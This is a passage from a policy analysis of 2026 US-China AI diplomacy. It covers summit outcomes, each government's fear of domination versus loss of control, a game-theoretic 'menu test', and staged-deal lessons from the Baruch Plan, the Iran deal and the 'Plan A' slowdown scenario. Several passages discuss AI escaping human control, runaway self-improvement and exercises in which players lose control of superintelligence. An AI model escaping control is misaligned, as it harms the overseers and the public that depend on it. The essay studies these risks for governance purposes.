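The talks resumed in September as part of trade negotiations in New York, where Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the AI discussion, CCTV News reported. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis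 communication between their militaries, according to ABC News.

The two governments used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling them the "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term AI and has replaced it with "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to the new name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text didn't use it.

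An American official who mentions superintelligence may therefore mean any AI, so the word is not evidence that he expects or fears a system far better than humans. The two names could also cause trouble later if a future American administration took "SI incidents" to mean only accidents with superhuman systems and decided it had no duty to report other incidents. In 1990, Genscher and Baker similarly left unclear how far "east" extended.

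In October, the Chinese foreign ministry declined to say when the new dialogue would first meet and referred the question to the responsible department, Beijing Daily reported. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

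Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, which he described as one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. Beijing may have agreed to everything Bessent described, but a spoken understanding that only one side has announced is easy to dispute later.

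It is unclear whether officials also held a round of their dialogue in November. On November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as due that month, which suggests the Shenzhen summit did not count as that round. The main result of the month was therefore Bessent's account of what the two leaders had agreed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

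### Evidence about China

Xi's public statements mostly concern loss of control. In Shenzhen he asked the United States to work with China to guard against the security risks of AI. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's main readers are Party officials, so the essay is harder than a summit remark to dismiss as a message to Washington.

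Some Chinese proposals are also specific. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished a list of hopes for the November talks from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Under that list, the two countries would define what counts as a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents each must report, how soon, and what should happen if one of them doesn't. These rules would barely slow American companies, so a wish to hold back the United States doesn't explain them well.

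However, either fear can lead someone to support "human control." A Chinese general who worries about American dominance would also like a rule that keeps American weapons from acting on their own.

China's behavior is weaker evidence that its government fears loss of control. Shanghai AI Lab tests models for extreme risks, as Singer noted, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results by last year. A government that was deeply afraid of losing control could have required all 13 to publish results.

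Beijing has done much more to avoid depending on American technology. In testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, compared China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but he said that American restrictions under Trump and Biden "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese government and made self-sufficiency a priority.

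China's caution about buying American chips fits this pattern. American rules issued in January 2026 require Nvidia's H200 chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. Fudan University says this has increased Chinese concern about tampering and backdoors. Beijing could also see accepting the terms as accepting Washington's authority over China's supply of computing power. A government that wanted only to catch up quickly might have bought the chips anyway.

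China's objections to export controls are less informative, because a country would object to them whether it feared domination or only wanted its companies to make more money.

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can match humans at most mental work. Their plans focus on using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, but Chan thinks most of the industry cares more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots. This agrees with Mazarr's finding that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition.

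If Chan is right, Beijing probably isn't inclined toward sabotage at present, because it does not expect one American training run to decide everything. But a government can fear that someone else will build something it has chosen not to build. Chan also testified in April, before the autumn's evidence of faster progress and the Qiushi essay. When Anthropic showed in the spring how well its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

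Taken together, China's actions point more clearly to a fear of American power than to a fear of runaway AI. This is mainly a fear of being cut off and held back, which is milder than a fear that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese concern about loss of control seems real and is growing, but so far the evidence for it is mostly statements.

### Evidence about the United States

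American leaders say openly that they want to stay ahead. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, according to Berkowitz. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the November summit he opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

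Bessent sounds more worried about safety, but he also treats the American lead as the basis for any talks. In May he said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". In November he called that lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This objection concerns Chinese power by the first of the two questions that separate the fears, because it would remain even if those models were perfectly obedient.

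The worry about non-state actors is separate from both fears, since a terrorist who uses a stolen model to attack banks is neither a dominant state nor an AI that has escaped human control. The United States and China can both dislike this danger without trusting each other, which may be why Bessent chose it as the starting point for talks. Fudan University observes that this choice also moved attention away from military competition between the two countries. Progress on this problem would give each government very little information about what the other fears most.

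The American record on chips is mixed. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Earlier in the year, it had approved licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips. These decisions suggest that the government neither feared Chinese AI above everything else nor cared only about exports. According to Fudan University, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged after the Beijing summit that Trump had said China could buy certain chips, but added that it would be "dumb" to sell technology that China could copy and use to leap ahead.

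Washington's chip export controls probably reflect concern about competition more than concern about safety. If Washington mainly feared an accident in a Chinese laboratory, it might have offered chips in return for safety commitments, but it has not done so.

Anthropic's paper makes a more elaborate case for staying ahead. The company wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, through tighter chip controls and measures to stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most advanced AI for repression at home and military advantage abroad. It also fears that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing. It believes a large lead would help with both problems and make safety talks with China more likely to succeed.

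This is Anthropic's position, not American policy, though it overlaps with Bessent's. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in it, because the company competes with Chinese developers. Its safety argument has some support. In one government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. But the test measured how easily people can misuse a model, not how likely the model is to escape control.

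Anthropic's paper treats a larger American lead as a way to make China more cooperative, which is its main weakness as advice on reassurance. A Chinese government that feared loss of control might be willing to learn from a country that was well ahead, but one that feared dominance would find a two-year lead alarming. The paper was published on May 14, while Trump was in Beijing, and Fudan University listed it among the signs of pressure in the United States to slow China down.

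There is fairly strong evidence that the United States fears a powerful China, but only weak evidence that top US officials fear losing control of AI. Many American researchers have that fear, but they don't make policy.

### Why stated fears are weak evidence

A government can gain by misrepresenting its fears. A country that is behind can cite safety concerns to slow the leader, while one that is ahead can use the threat from its rival to justify racing and to win its laboratories funding and exemptions from regulation. Either can do this without lying outright, by emphasizing whichever fear is more useful.

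Governments also hide fears. If Beijing admitted that it feared American AI, it would be telling Washington that the pressure was working. Anthropic suspects a similar motive behind claims that export controls are futile. It says these claims come mainly from Chinese officials and state media, and suggests that they hope to influence American policy. Executives at Chinese AI companies, by contrast, complain that they don't have enough chips.

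A government's statements can be weak evidence of which fear drives it. Suppose American analysts think China is equally likely to mainly fear loss of control or mainly fear dominance. Suppose also that a government that mainly fears loss of control would call for human control of AI 95 percent of the time, and one that mainly fears dominance would do so 80 percent of the time, because the call is easy to make and sounds responsible. Hearing China make the call should then raise the analysts' estimate that it mainly fears loss of control only from 50 to about 54 percent.

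The two governments can learn more about each other's fears from actions that require a sacrifice. Suppose China made its own leading developers delay new models until they had passed strict safety tests. If 60 percent of governments that mainly feared loss of control would do this, but only 20 percent of those that mainly feared dominance, the estimated probability that China mainly fears loss of control should rise from 50 to 75 percent. Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government's response to a binding rule of that kind would be better evidence than anything its leaders have said at a summit.

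Even a country's actions can be misleading evidence of which fear drives it. China might delay its models to censor them more thoroughly, and the United States might restrict chip exports to please voters.

### A menu test

The leading state could learn more by making the rival choose. It would offer two packages and let the rival have only one:

1. Safety inspection without caps. Inspectors check how the leading state trains and monitors its AI, but it can build as much as it likes.
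2. Caps without safety inspection. The leading state limits its AI, and inspectors count chips without examining whether its systems are safe.

A rival that fears loss of control should prefer the inspections, and a rival that fears dominance should prefer the caps. The earlier formula for a rival's expected harm, (1 − p) × W + p × C, shows when this holds. Suppose the chance of escape, p, is 20 percent and the winner takes all, so W is 1. The inspections would cut p to 10 percent, and the caps would cut W to 0.25. The rival's choice then depends on C, the harm it expects from an uncontrolled AI.

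| C | Harm with no agreement | Harm with inspection only | Harm with caps only | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Caps |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Caps |
| 7 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Indifferent |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | Inspection |

The second row shows how the test can go wrong, because the rival's choice depends on how well each package works as well as on what the rival fears. With C at 5, the rival expects a harm of 1.0 from loss of control and 0.8 from dominance, yet it chooses the caps because they remove three-quarters of the danger from dominance, while the inspections remove only half of the danger from loss of control.

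Offering the caps at several depths would help show roughly how much a rival fears an uncontrolled AI, because a rival that fears it more would need deeper caps before switching from inspection. With these numbers, a rival with a C of 5 would switch once the caps cut W to 0.5, but one with a C of 7 would switch only once they cut it to 0.25.

Caps also tend to delay dangerous systems, so they appeal to a rival with either fear. If the caps in the table also cut p to 15 percent, the rival would choose inspection only if C were above about 14. To avoid appealing to both fears, the leading state could offer to limit how many copies of its models it runs, but not the size of its training runs. That would reduce its power but do little to lower the chance of building something uncontrollable.

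The offer has to be real, because a rival that is only answering a survey can give whichever answer it thinks will bring a better offer later. The leading state would have to commit to carrying out the package the rival picked, and it may not be willing to accept the caps.

The test is also unreliable in the other direction. The United States would very likely prefer inspecting Chinese laboratories to capping AI in both countries, even if it did not fear losing control, because it would lose its lead under a cap.

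Diplomacy so far offers only a crude version of the test. In Geneva the Americans offered to discuss safety and the Chinese asked for chips, a request that fits a fear of dominance because chips would have narrowed the gap between the two countries. In 2026 China accepted a safety dialogue while the United States was still tightening its chip rules, which suggests that Beijing now sees some value in safety talks alone. But agreeing to talks is a much smaller concession than accepting inspections, and China may hope to bring up chips again once the talks begin.

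### How a rival could defeat the test

A rival that wanted secrets would choose inspection regardless of what it feared. In the table, a rival with C at 2 prefers the caps by 0.5. If it expected its inspectors to learn secrets worth more than 0.5 to it, perhaps training methods or weaknesses in American security, it would ask for inspection instead. The leading state would then conclude that the rival feared loss of control, and would show its laboratories to a government that mainly wanted to catch up.

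Both sides can realistically worry that the other will use safety talks to gather information about them. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials see the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. If Americans value the talks partly for that reason, they should expect Chinese officials to value them as a way to learn about the United States.

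Secrecy can also distort the choice in the other direction. A rival with C at 10 prefers inspection to the caps by 0.3. If the inspections were mutual and the rival thought it would lose more than 0.3 by opening its own laboratories, it would choose the caps and appear to fear dominance.

The leading state could add a version of the inspections that reveals almost nothing, such as the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose. A rival that cared about safety should still find this useful, but one that wanted secrets would switch to the caps. Suppose C is 2 and secrets are worth 0.8 to the rival. Ordinary inspections would leave it with a net harm of 0.3, less than the 0.6 from the caps. Inspections that revealed no secrets would leave it with a net harm of 1.1, so it would choose the caps.

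The result would still need careful interpretation. A sincere rival might reject the neutral data center because it doesn't trust the equipment, or because its scientists want to learn the safety methods themselves. A patient spy might accept it, then complain that the results were too vague and ask for a little more access each year. A rival that hoped to overtake and dominate the leading state would want the caps as much as a frightened one would, so choosing them may not reveal its motive.

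### Governments that want several things at once

The test assumes that a government has a single set of preferences. Bessent had publicly described differences between his Treasury Department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, although after the Shenzhen summit he said everyone was following Trump's instructions. Trump has been less enthusiastic about guardrails than Bessent. In China, policymakers want companies to use Chinese chips, while the companies would like more American ones. According to Anthropic, an executive in China called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

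Disagreements like these can make a government's choice almost arbitrary. Suppose three groups of officials in Beijing have equal influence and rank the options as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | Caps | No agreement | Inspection |
| Scientists | Inspection | Caps | No agreement |
| Industry officials | No agreement | Inspection | Caps |

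The generals dislike mutual inspection because it would expose military networks, and the industry officials dislike caps because they would apply to Chinese companies too. Two of the three groups prefer inspection to caps, two prefer caps to no agreement, and two prefer no agreement to inspection. Whichever option Beijing chose, a majority would have preferred another one. If officials compared inspection with no agreement first and then compared the winner with caps, they would end up with caps. If they compared caps with inspection first, they would end up with no agreement.

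Washington could misread either outcome as a sign of what China fears. It would learn more by finding out which officials took part in the decision. The commerce ministry's role in the September talks, for instance, may have made chips and trade more prominent than if scientists had led the Chinese side.

The balance between groups can also change faster than a treaty can. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Trump's party had just lost seats in the midterm elections, and his term ends in January 2029. In Beijing, an accident with a Chinese model could give scientists more influence, while a successful American cyberattack would probably strengthen the generals.

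## Exchanging assurances in stages

A government that can't be sure what its rival fears, or who will be in charge there in three years, has good reason to avoid one big bargain. It can instead offer a small concession and see how the rival behaves before offering more. The order of concessions matters because neither side wants to go first. The pace matters too, because a shift in power that is harmless over seven years can cause a war if it happens in one.

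### Why small steps keep the peace

In the worked example about preventive war, the leading state can keep the peace if the rival's chance of winning falls by 0.05 a year instead of dropping from 0.40 to 0.05 at once. The table shows how much the leading state must offer each year.

| Year | Rival's chance of winning | Share of this year's prize it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 70% |
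| 3 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 6 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 7 and later | 0.10, then 0.05 | None |

Together these payments are worth 3 today, the same as a war. The rival receives each one while it could still gain something by fighting, so it never depends on a promise that the leading state could safely break.

The first steps are the most dangerous. When the rival's chance of winning a war is 0.40, it can fall by only about 0.08 in a year without causing one. Once the chance is down to 0.20, the leading state can prevent a war however far it falls next, because giving the rival a single year's prize is then worth as much to the rival as fighting. A rival that wants lasting protection has to obtain it before its chance falls that low.

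Small steps prevent the war, but the rival still ends up weak and gets nothing. It may tolerate this if it loses only influence. But suppose it also expects to lose something worth 10 in year 8, such as its independence. Even if the leading state gave it the whole prize for seven years, peace would be worth only about 0.4 to it, and it would fight at once. The steps have to stop before this rival becomes defenseless, or the rival has to be able to undo them.

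Dividing an exchange into steps also reduces the risk of going first. Suppose each side gives up something it values at 10 and receives something it values at 15. In a single exchange, the side that moves first could lose 10. If they exchange a tenth at a time, the first mover risks only 1. A partner that cheats at the first step gains 1.5 but loses the 5 it would have gained from the whole exchange. Cheating becomes attractive in the last two steps, when finishing the exchange would gain the partner at most 1, so both sides need some benefit that continues afterward.

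### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should make the first concession on atomic energy. On June 14, President Truman's delegate Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of the ones it had.

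Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would work out the controls later, and the great powers would keep their vetoes.

Each side's plan would have made the other take the greater risk first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb project and let foreigners survey its territory for uranium while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

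American conduct did little to reassure Moscow. On July 1, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow could still block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The two countries might have tried trading bombs for inspections a few at a time. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and each could destroy much of a city, so it would have kept a frightening advantage until it gave up the last one. Even then, it would have known how to build more. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, considers the Baruch Plan not hopelessly far from working. That seems too optimistic, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August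 1945 and would probably have refused any plan that stopped that effort.

AI chips are easier to trade in small amounts than an arsenal of nine bombs, since a state can give up a thousand chips and still have most of its computing power. A discovery that suddenly makes superintelligence possible would be much harder to divide.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran and six world powers successfully carried out a smaller exchange before they agreed to a deal in which Iran would act first. Under an interim deal reached in November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent, a level from which it could have produced bomb material much faster. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in installments, some of which depended on how far it had diluted the uranium it already had.

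The full deal followed in July 2015. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. International inspectors confirmed these steps on January 16, 2016, and the United States and the European Union lifted many of their sanctions the same day. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. If Iran broke the deal, UN sanctions could return without a new vote to impose them.

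These arrangements protected the other powers much better than they protected Iran. The other powers had a year to respond to an Iranian breach and could impose a penalty that no veto could stop. If the United States broke its word, Iran could complain and stop complying, but it had no comparable way to penalize the Americans.

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within its limits. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. The European governments stayed in, but many European companies left Iran because doing business there risked American sanctions. The withdrawal happened because a new president wanted something different, which Patell and Guest call a type shift, and not because power had suddenly shifted. Dividing the deal into steps had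 not prevented this.

The steps reduced Iran's losses, because it could rebuild much of what it had given up. It kept to the limits for a year and then broke them a few at a time, saying it would return to them if it got the promised economic benefits. This gave Iran some bargaining power but alarmed its enemies. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons.

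Israel attacked Iran on June 13, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran had declared all three to inspectors, although foreign intelligence services would have known about them anyway. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, so the attacks made its remaining uranium harder to track.

The provision for automatically restoring sanctions worked as its designers intended, but only against Iran. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, most of the Security Council said the country had lost that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it successfully in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, three weeks before the provision was due to expire. Russia and China refused to recognize them, so enforcing the legally automatic penalty still depended on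 each country's cooperation. The restored sanctions did not lead to a settlement either, and the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran on February 28, 2026.

A rival considering a staged AI agreement should ask what would happen if the leading state broke the agreement, as well as what would happen if the rival did.

### Plan A

The most detailed staged design for AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group calling for a "verified slowdown".

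| When | What the two countries do | Whether they could return to where they started |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Declare their chips and stop new training runs for about six months | Yes, by restarting the runs |
| Early 2030s | Publish their research, build monitored data centers and raise the limit on AI's abilities together | Partly: they could destroy the data centers but not forget the research |
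| Mid-2030s | Stop at AI as capable as top human experts and use it for safety research | Partly, with much more to destroy |
| About 2040 | Give trusted AI systems control of nuclear weapons, then allow superintelligence | Probably not |

The countries would first find nearly all the world's AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, puts the estimate at 98.5 percent. The authors calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, also argues that hidden chips shouldn't prevent a deal. If a small secret project could build superintelligence in two years, he says, today's largest projects could do it in months, so having no deal would be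 even more dangerous.

The main concession to China is total research transparency, which would give it access to American methods. Logs of research at the data centers would appear online as the work happened. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly inspections because a company could do a great deal between them. He also thinks China is probably stealing many of the methods already, which would make the concession smaller.

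China would partly catch up in computing power too. In the scenario, the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI computing power before the deal and China has 8 percent, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson. By 2040 they have 35 and 20 percent, so the American advantage falls from ten to one to less than two to one.

The new computing power would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By one estimate, every tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. An improvement that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

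The authors therefore want each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centers, an arrangement they call "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending them a code. The countries would also build their new data centers within each other's reach. The Americans might build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, so that either country could seize or destroy the other's chips without bombing the other's homeland. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier suggested keeping data centers away from cities for a similar reason.

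### The odds of adoption and collapse

The authors do not expect governments to adopt Plan A. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance. The later range from 80,000 Hours, 5 to 20 percent, covers Plan A or something like it. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

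Friedman also reports the authors' estimate that the agreement, once in place, would have about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the later odds of adoption are right, the two countries have only about a 3 to 10 percent chance of adopting such a plan and keeping it working for a decade. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

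The risk of collapse limits how slowly the two countries can go. If the risk were the same every year, a 48 percent risk over ten years would mean about 28 percent over five years and 73 percent over twenty. Smaller steps are each safer, but they take longer, which gives elections, wars and accidents more time to end the deal. Astral Codex Ten makes this argument using the history of arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the Iran deal barely lasted two years.

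### Terms that both capitals could accept

Friedman thinks Plan A confuses a shared interest with a deal that both governments would sign. An offer of American methods and time to catch up might attract Beijing, but those are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment, even though it might satisfy Washington.

Better inspections can't produce an agreement if the two sides' terms don't overlap. Suppose China would sign only if it could have at least 20 percent of the world's computing power, and the United States only if China had no more than 15 percent. Even if inspectors could measure China's share perfectly, no share would be acceptable to both.

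In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a similar argument that China might accept equality with the United States but not a treaty that made it permanently inferior. If so, he thinks there is probably no deal that both countries would accept. He also points out that governments have often signed deals that looked impossible until a crisis changed their minds.

Kokotajlo replies that the terms are open to negotiation. In the scenario, the United States gives up its lead in methods but keeps some of its lead in computing power, and negotiators could add or remove other concessions. This could work if the two countries care about different things. For example, if the United States mainly wants more chips than China, and China mainly wants to understand American methods, each could give up what it values less. Changing the terms would not help if both insisted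 on being ahead overall.

China may also see no need for a deal. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the United States is perhaps eight months ahead in AI models, while China leads in batteries, electricity and robots. A government that does not expect defeat might not accept foreign monitoring to avoid it. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But whichever country was ahead would still have less reason to sign.

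The same critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while people use it. American regulators consider this dangerous, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents argue until they agree on a ban. The critic doubts that either government would put much of its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. Plan A's author answered that even without a procedure, openness would be better than the present race. That may be true of the result, but it doesn't make either government more willing to sign. Baruch and Gromyko also disagreed about who could block a decision.

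### Data centers within a rival's reach

Exchanging data centers is meant to deter cheating, but Friedman warns that it could invite attack. Nuclear deterrence is more stable when each side's weapons can survive a first strike, but exposed data centers would be valuable and easy to destroy. In a crisis or after a false alarm, each government might hurry to seize or destroy the other's before losing its own.

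A government might also attack for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a case in which China depends less on AI chips than the United States does. Suppose losing the chips would cut American output by 40 percent and Chinese output by 15 percent. If the two economies started out equal, China's would end up more than 40 percent larger. A Chinese government that cared enough about its relative power might start the destruction on purpose.

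Davidson fears the reverse, that nobody would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers, but it would expect to lose its own in return. Each country would keep only the older chips it had stored at home, and the American advantage would go back to ten to one. Punishing the cheater would therefore leave China relatively weaker. The fear of retaliation that keeps countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here keep them from enforcing the agreement.

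Kokotajlo wants the destruction to harm the government that carries it out, so that nobody uses it over a tariff or a minor dispute. He expects a government to do this only if it faces something worse, such as losing all its power. He accepts that other countries might hesitate if a new American president decided that superintelligence was safe and went ahead. But he argues that they would hesitate only if the danger looked small, and that several years of shared research would have left everyone better prepared.

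This reply is stronger for a rival that fears dominance than for one that fears loss of control. A government that sees its own defeat coming has a clear reason to act, but evidence that an AI may escape is likely to be disputed, and governments might have only days to decide. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically, but then a false alarm could wreck both economies.

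He proposes instead that the two countries stop adding chips and let methods improve slowly, at least at first. They could add chips later if this proved unsafe, but they would find it very hard to scrap chips their economies had come to rely on. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers to add chips and hold back new methods, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because the safest systems may need much more computing power.

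### Starting with narrow, reversible steps

Friedman sees something like Plan A as a distant possibility and would begin with much smaller commitments. The two countries could notify each other of certain activities, allow limited visits to civilian data centers, test for the same catastrophic abilities and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States could ease some export controls while keeping the right to restore them. From the start, he would also want withdrawal periods, outside help with disputes and domestic laws that could survive a change of leaders.

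Each country would lose little by taking any of these steps if the other side cheated, and a government that objected to one could still accept the rest. Both sides would also learn which commitments the other was willing to keep. But most of the steps would not slow AI development, so the rival would still be exposed to the shift in power it fears. Iran and its partners needed more than two years to get from their interim deal to the main exchange. Countries negotiating over AI may not have that long. In July Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, and the AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts.

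Another proposal is to agree in advance on the conditions for larger steps, which could avoid this delay. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent. People who now oppose a slowdown would agree to consider one if enough of these signs appeared. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor such an agreement, because AI developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction.

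Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should move first. He estimates that leading AI companies use perhaps half their computing power for research and training. The government could limit this share to 20 percent and leave the rest for serving customers. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. The government could then ask China to adopt a similar rule within weeks. He expects China to gain only a little ground, since much of its progress depends on copying American work.

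Such a limit would be a stronger signal than a summit speech because American companies would bear a cost. Washington could also lift it if China did not respond. That option would protect the United States but make the limit less reassuring to China, which would still have to worry that the next president might lift it.

A slowdown can still end in loss of control if the participants don't use the time to make progress on safety. The AI Futures Project has run about ten exercises in which players begin with an informal agreement to try something like Plan A. These went much better on average than exercises that began with a race. But in roughly two of them, the players restricted computing power without opening up research, and made little progress on safety. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, AI advanced quickly to superintelligence, and the players lost control of it.
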